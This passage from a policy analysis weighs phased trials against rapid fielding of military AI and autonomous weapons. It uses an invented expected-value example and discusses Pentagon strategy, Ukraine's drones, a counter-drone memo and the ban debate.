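The early users had found the problem, but the Army rewarded persistence and gave junior leaders few ways to report bad news. Setting a limit in advance, and giving someone outside the program the power to enforce it, might have fixed that where more evidence would not have.

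### When a trial is worth the delay

An invented example shows how the first four premises affect the fifth. Suppose a new system has an 80 percent chance of being sound and a 20 percent chance of having a hidden defect. A sound system saves ten lives a month. A defective one saves nobody and, if the military fields it fully, causes a disaster that kills H people.

If the military fields the system everywhere at once, the expected number of lives saved over 12 months, minus lives lost, is

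0.8 × 120 − 0.2 × H = 96 − 0.2H

The alternative is to start with a three-month trial at one-tenth scale. A sound system then saves one life a month during the trial and ten a month for the remaining nine months, or 93 in all. A defective system costs a tenth of H during the trial. The trial has an 80 percent chance of exposing the defect, which leaves a 20 percent chance that the military goes on to full fielding and loses another H lives. The expected result is

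0.8 × 93 − 0.2 × (0.1H + 0.2H) = 74.4 − 0.06H

The trial's delay results in 21.6 expected deaths, but the trial prevents 0.14H expected deaths, so it is the better choice when H is more than about 154.

Whether to field a system at once or after a trial depends on what it could destroy by mistake. For a gun that fires over empty scrub, the worst plausible mistake might kill 20 people. Fielding it at once would save an expected 92 lives, against about 73 with the trial. If the same gun stands near an airport, the worst mistake might be shooting down an airliner with 300 people aboard. Immediate fielding would then save an expected 36 lives, against about 56 with the trial.

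The 80 percent figure for exposing a defect also rests on the assumption that someone will stop the program once the trial reveals the defect. If the trial reveals 80 percent of defects but officials act on only half of those, only 40 percent of defective systems are stopped. The table changes only this assumption.

| Chance that the trial stops a defective system | Lives at risk (H) above which the trial is better |
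|---|---|
| 100% | 120 |
| 80% | 154 |
| 40% | 360 |
| 20% | 1,080 |
| 10% or less | Never |

At 10 percent, the trial causes as many deaths as it prevents, and the delay is a pure loss. On these numbers, an organization that never acts on bad results would do better to skip the trial. Supporters of phasing have to show that somebody will act on the results, because making the trial longer or more realistic doesn't answer this objection.

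The sum also gives every life equal weight, regardless of who bears the risk. The ten people saved each month might be soldiers on the base, while those killed by a defect might live in the village next to it. A commander is responsible for her soldiers, and the villagers have no say in how fast she fields the system. Some people would therefore require a trial even when H is well below 154.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

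In the strategy he signed on 9 January 2026, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what the people responsible for it intend. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying such barriers are "now treated as operational risks".

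Treating delay as a risk is right. In the invented example, waiting leads to 21.6 expected deaths, and an official who counted only the deaths from defects would miss them all. The toll could be much higher in a war with a strong enemy. Steckler writes that when a nation is fighting to survive, fielding a system too late can be as deadly as fielding it too soon. He adds that some preparation takes years however urgent the need, because soldiers need new training and tactics, and factories need parts that only China now makes in quantity. A military that waits for war before it adopts drones may not have time to learn how to use them.

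Hegseth also wants the military to learn by using AI. Under the strategy, units try new tools in the field, report back within days and get updates faster than an enemy can adapt. This is consistent with much of the argument for phasing, since both rest on the idea that use reveals things that tests miss. But the strategy has no rule linking the results to a system's authority. The department will measure how fast it deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and will base future funding mainly on use and effects. A program could therefore get more money because more soldiers used its software, even if they were accepting more of its mistakes. Measuring effects on missions would help if harmful effects were counted too.

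The claim about alignment is too broad to hold for everything in the strategy. One project, GenAI.mil, gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Another, the command-post program Agent Network, covers work from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. A bad summary of a travel policy harms almost nobody, so a trial for that use would mostly add delay. An agent that helps choose targets could make mistakes serious enough to justify a trial. Hegseth doesn't say how serious a possible mistake would have to be to justify moving more slowly.

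#### How much time testing takes

Removing tests speeds up fielding only if tests are causing the delay. Replicator, a Biden administration program, promised thousands of drones within two years but had delivered hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Two officials who worked on it blamed bureaucracy. Steckler points to the military's slow existing contracts and to a selection committee whose members may have lacked technical expertise. Fewer tests would not have fixed either problem. Most of the drones were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and whose early tests had been too limited to prepare them for the jamming in Ukraine.

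Rushing a system's development can even delay its fielding. The first THAAD missile-defense system entered service in 2008, 16 years after Lockheed won the contract. The company told Congress that rushed development and quality-control problems had caused years of failed tests.

Faster software also helps less when another step limits the result. An American intelligence official said that older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets staff could process a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. If the official's figures apply to that campaign, staff could process about 15 times as many targets as the forces struck, and could have used some of that spare capacity to check old intelligence, such as the record that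 listed the school at Minab as a military site, without slowing the campaign.

The new board's waiver power has limits. According to Steckler, a statute requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. The senior reviews of autonomous weapons are only department policy, but it is unclear whether the board can waive them, because the 2023 directive gives that power to the deputy secretary.

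### What Ukraine staged and what it skipped

Ukraine is the best evidence for speed, because it has fielded new drone software while at war and on a very large scale. It says it deploys about 9,000 drones a day.

Most of these are small drones that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. Russian jammers can cut the link between pilot and drone, often just before impact. If the link fails, *terminal guidance* software keeps the drone flying toward a target the pilot has already selected. Other software recognizes and classifies possible targets, or navigates without GPS by comparing camera images with stored ones. Some units avoid jamming without giving software more authority by flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable back to the pilot.

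In American terms, a drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, since a person chooses the target. Ukraine has kept most of its drones at about that stage, and it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Swarms, in which drones coordinate with one another, still work under at least one pilot's control. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance software, called reports about them "overstated". According to Steckler, autonomy remains limited because people still do better than the available software and soldiers tolerate less unreliability when more is at stake. Ukraine did widen the software's role in steps, but apparently because of what worked and not because officials had defined stages in advance.

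Ukraine skipped most of the testing that used to come before approval. Testing and approving an uncrewed system took one to two years before 2022 and can now take as little as two weeks. Ukraine accepts the extra failures because it is fighting for survival and the drones are cheap enough to abandon. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes badly, "we simply stop using it". That decision is a kind of gate, and it is more reliable than the Army's gate for the Shadow because the people who see the failures can act on them the same day.

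#### What the results show

The best-known result, from a March 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites, is that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. The Fourth Law sells its guidance module for $300. If the drone itself costs $1,000 and the module raises the share that arrive from 15 to 75 percent, the army's spending per arriving drone would fall from about $6,700 to about $1,700, a gain large enough to justify a lot of haste.

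But the precision of these strikes remained low, so a drone that reached its target did not always hit it. The figures also leave out how often the software struck something other than what the pilot selected. That mistake is especially hard to count because a drone that has lost its link can't send back pictures of what it hit. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2025 that AI was in use "virtually everywhere" but could make mistakes.

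Ukraine's choice makes sense in terms of the invented example. When a small drone goes astray, usually only the drone is lost, though at worst it kills people near where it lands. A working drone may save soldiers the same day. H is therefore low, which favors speed. The same reasoning gives much less support to fielding a long-range missile battery in two weeks.

Ukraine's experience is also a reason to try shortening trials before abolishing them. If the invented trial lasted one month instead of three and still stopped 80 percent of defective systems, it would be worthwhile whenever H exceeded about 51. But a shorter trial finds as many faults only if the system is used as much. A Ukrainian unit can learn a lot in two weeks because it launches drones every day against an enemy who is trying to stop them. An American air base that sees two suspicious drones a month would need years to gather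 the same experience, unless it staged many raids with a mock enemy.

### The counter-drone memo as a compromise

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 is meant to speed up fielding at home while keeping some testing. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it covers military bases, critical infrastructure and other domestic sites. The memo relies mainly on interim, conditional or time-limited approvals, which let operators use systems of low or manageable risk before the paperwork is complete. According to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the rules on when troops may use counter-drone weapons have not changed.

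The three kinds of approval offer different amounts of protection. Suppose fifty bases want a new version of the gun's software. Under a 90-day approval covering all fifty guns, a shared fault could cause a disaster at every base on the first night. A conditional approval for five guns is much closer to the trial in the invented example. An interim approval may limit only the paperwork. The memo lets officials choose, so its value as a compromise will depend on how often they restrict numbers and conditions as well as time.

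An approval can be set to lapse unless someone reviews the results, so that the guns return to the previous stage by default. The end date does little except create work if officials routinely renew the approval.

#### Which way the memo leans

According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. That is a fair rule, but the paperwork favors approval. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official doesn't answer within 30 days, the person who asked must tell the secretary's office. Vincent reports that in the corrected copy from November, Hegseth also tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The published accounts don't mention a similar record for approvals.

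An official with a doubtful case can therefore avoid trouble by saying yes. A simple fix would be to require half a page for each approval as well, stating the evidence for it, what the unit must record and which result would end the approval. This would take about an hour and give whoever makes the next decision a written record to consult.

Other parts of the memo should save time at little risk. One service can rely on another's tests, and nobody may repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The task force will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so if one base learns that its gun misidentifies gliders as drones, the other 49 could find out there. The weak point is the word "material", because an official in a hurry could treat a new airfield as the same use even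 though its birds and air traffic are different.

The corrected copy also omits a line assigning a deputy general counsel to help coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon hasn't explained why. Units must still send completed legal reviews to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser, so the change may be only organizational.

#### Lasers on the Texas border

Earlier in 2026 the government had fielded a counter-drone weapon before finishing a safety review. *FAA says military can use anti-drone lasers in U.S. airspace* (Demirjian) describes how border officials borrowed a high-energy laser from the Pentagon and fired it at what turned out to be a metallic balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which hadn't approved the lasers, closed the airspace over El Paso on 10 February. It planned to keep the airspace closed for ten days but reopened it within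 hours under pressure from the White House. Later that month soldiers used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the border agency. *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that the FAA then closed more airspace around Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso.

After a two-month standoff, the FAA completed a safety assessment and found that the systems posed no increased risk to the flying public. Supporters of speed are partly right that the review would only have delayed a safe weapon, but the assessment concerned the danger to aircraft, and both mistakes were about identifying the target. A limited first stage could have caught that problem by requiring crews to check suspected drones with other agencies, without firing, and count how many were friendly or harmless. It might also have avoided two airspace closures. Neither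 account attributes the mistakes to AI, and people with a new weapon can misidentify targets without it.

### Whether stages create momentum

Critics of autonomous weapons have a different worry, that phasing makes full autonomy more likely. Each step looks small once the previous one has gone well, and nobody has to justify the whole move to full autonomy at once.

Each step can also make it harder to go back. Suppose the air base needs four gunners when the gun fires only on consent. After it moves to firing unless vetoed, one gunner can supervise, so the commander sends the other three elsewhere. A year later the software develops a fault and she wants to return to firing on consent, but she no longer has enough gunners to do that in a large raid. The gun therefore stays in veto mode or moves on to firing on its own. Similarly, Steckler describes the wider military as resisting a new method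 at first, then clinging to it once the change is under way.

This worry is justified, but fielding everything at once wouldn't remove the pressure, because the January strategy rewards fast adoption whether or not a program has stages. Without stages, the same pressure could push a weapon to full autonomy in one step, with less evidence and fewer chances to object. Ukraine's experience also suggests that the slide isn't inevitable. Ukraine has had strong reasons to replace its pilots, but it has trained tens of thousands more because the software wasn't good enough.

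That example is less reassuring when the software is only a little better than a person, or just cheaper. The commander can prepare for that case by keeping enough trained gunners to run the previous stage and counting their pay as part of the cost of the new stage. If the Pentagon won't pay for that, it has made the step irreversible, and passing the gate should require much stronger evidence.

### Whether testing can justify full autonomy against people

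Some people reject the last stage on principle when the targets are human. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has repeatedly called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which he calls "politically unacceptable". He has also given a platform to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of roughly 270 civil society groups. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons under strict limits on their targets, duration, area and scale, with people supervising them and able to step in.

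Under those recommendations, the air-base gun could probably fire unless the gunner vetoed it, because it shoots at drones and the gunner watches it. It could not fire unsupervised, and it would have to avoid places where civilians are present, which rules out using it on the approach over the village. The Red Cross's limits resemble those of a stage in phased fielding, but it wants them to be permanent, and no amount of evidence would lift its ban on targeting people.

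The United States has argued in UN talks in Geneva that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and that autonomy could reduce civilian deaths by making attacks more precise. Other military powers, including Russia and India, have also resisted a binding treaty. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement.

Whether testing can answer an objection to autonomous weapons depends on the reason for it. One objection is that software can't reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, or notice that a soldier is trying to surrender. Testing could in principle answer this, though nobody has shown a test that comes close. Another objection is that a person ought to decide whether another person dies, because only a person can understand what that means, show mercy and answer for the decision. This objection would still apply if a machine made half as many mistakes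 as soldiers do.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that refusing such a machine would lead to more innocent deaths, and that people killed by a tired, frightened soldier gain nothing from a human having made the decision. This argument is decisive for anyone who cares only about the number of deaths, but not for someone who also cares how a person is killed. Testing cannot settle this disagreement, so governments have to settle it by deciding what they will permit.

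Phased fielding can still govern the steps below a ban on autonomous attacks on people, and such a ban would stop programs from spending years gathering evidence for a step they may never take. But the ban needs a precise definition, and terminal guidance shows how hard that is to write. Suppose a drone pilot selects an enemy soldier, the link fails three seconds before impact, and the soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands. The drone is semi-autonomous under the American directive because a person chose the target, yet nobody can call it off. Nobody could call off an artillery shell either, but the drone can turn to follow the soldier if he steps aside.
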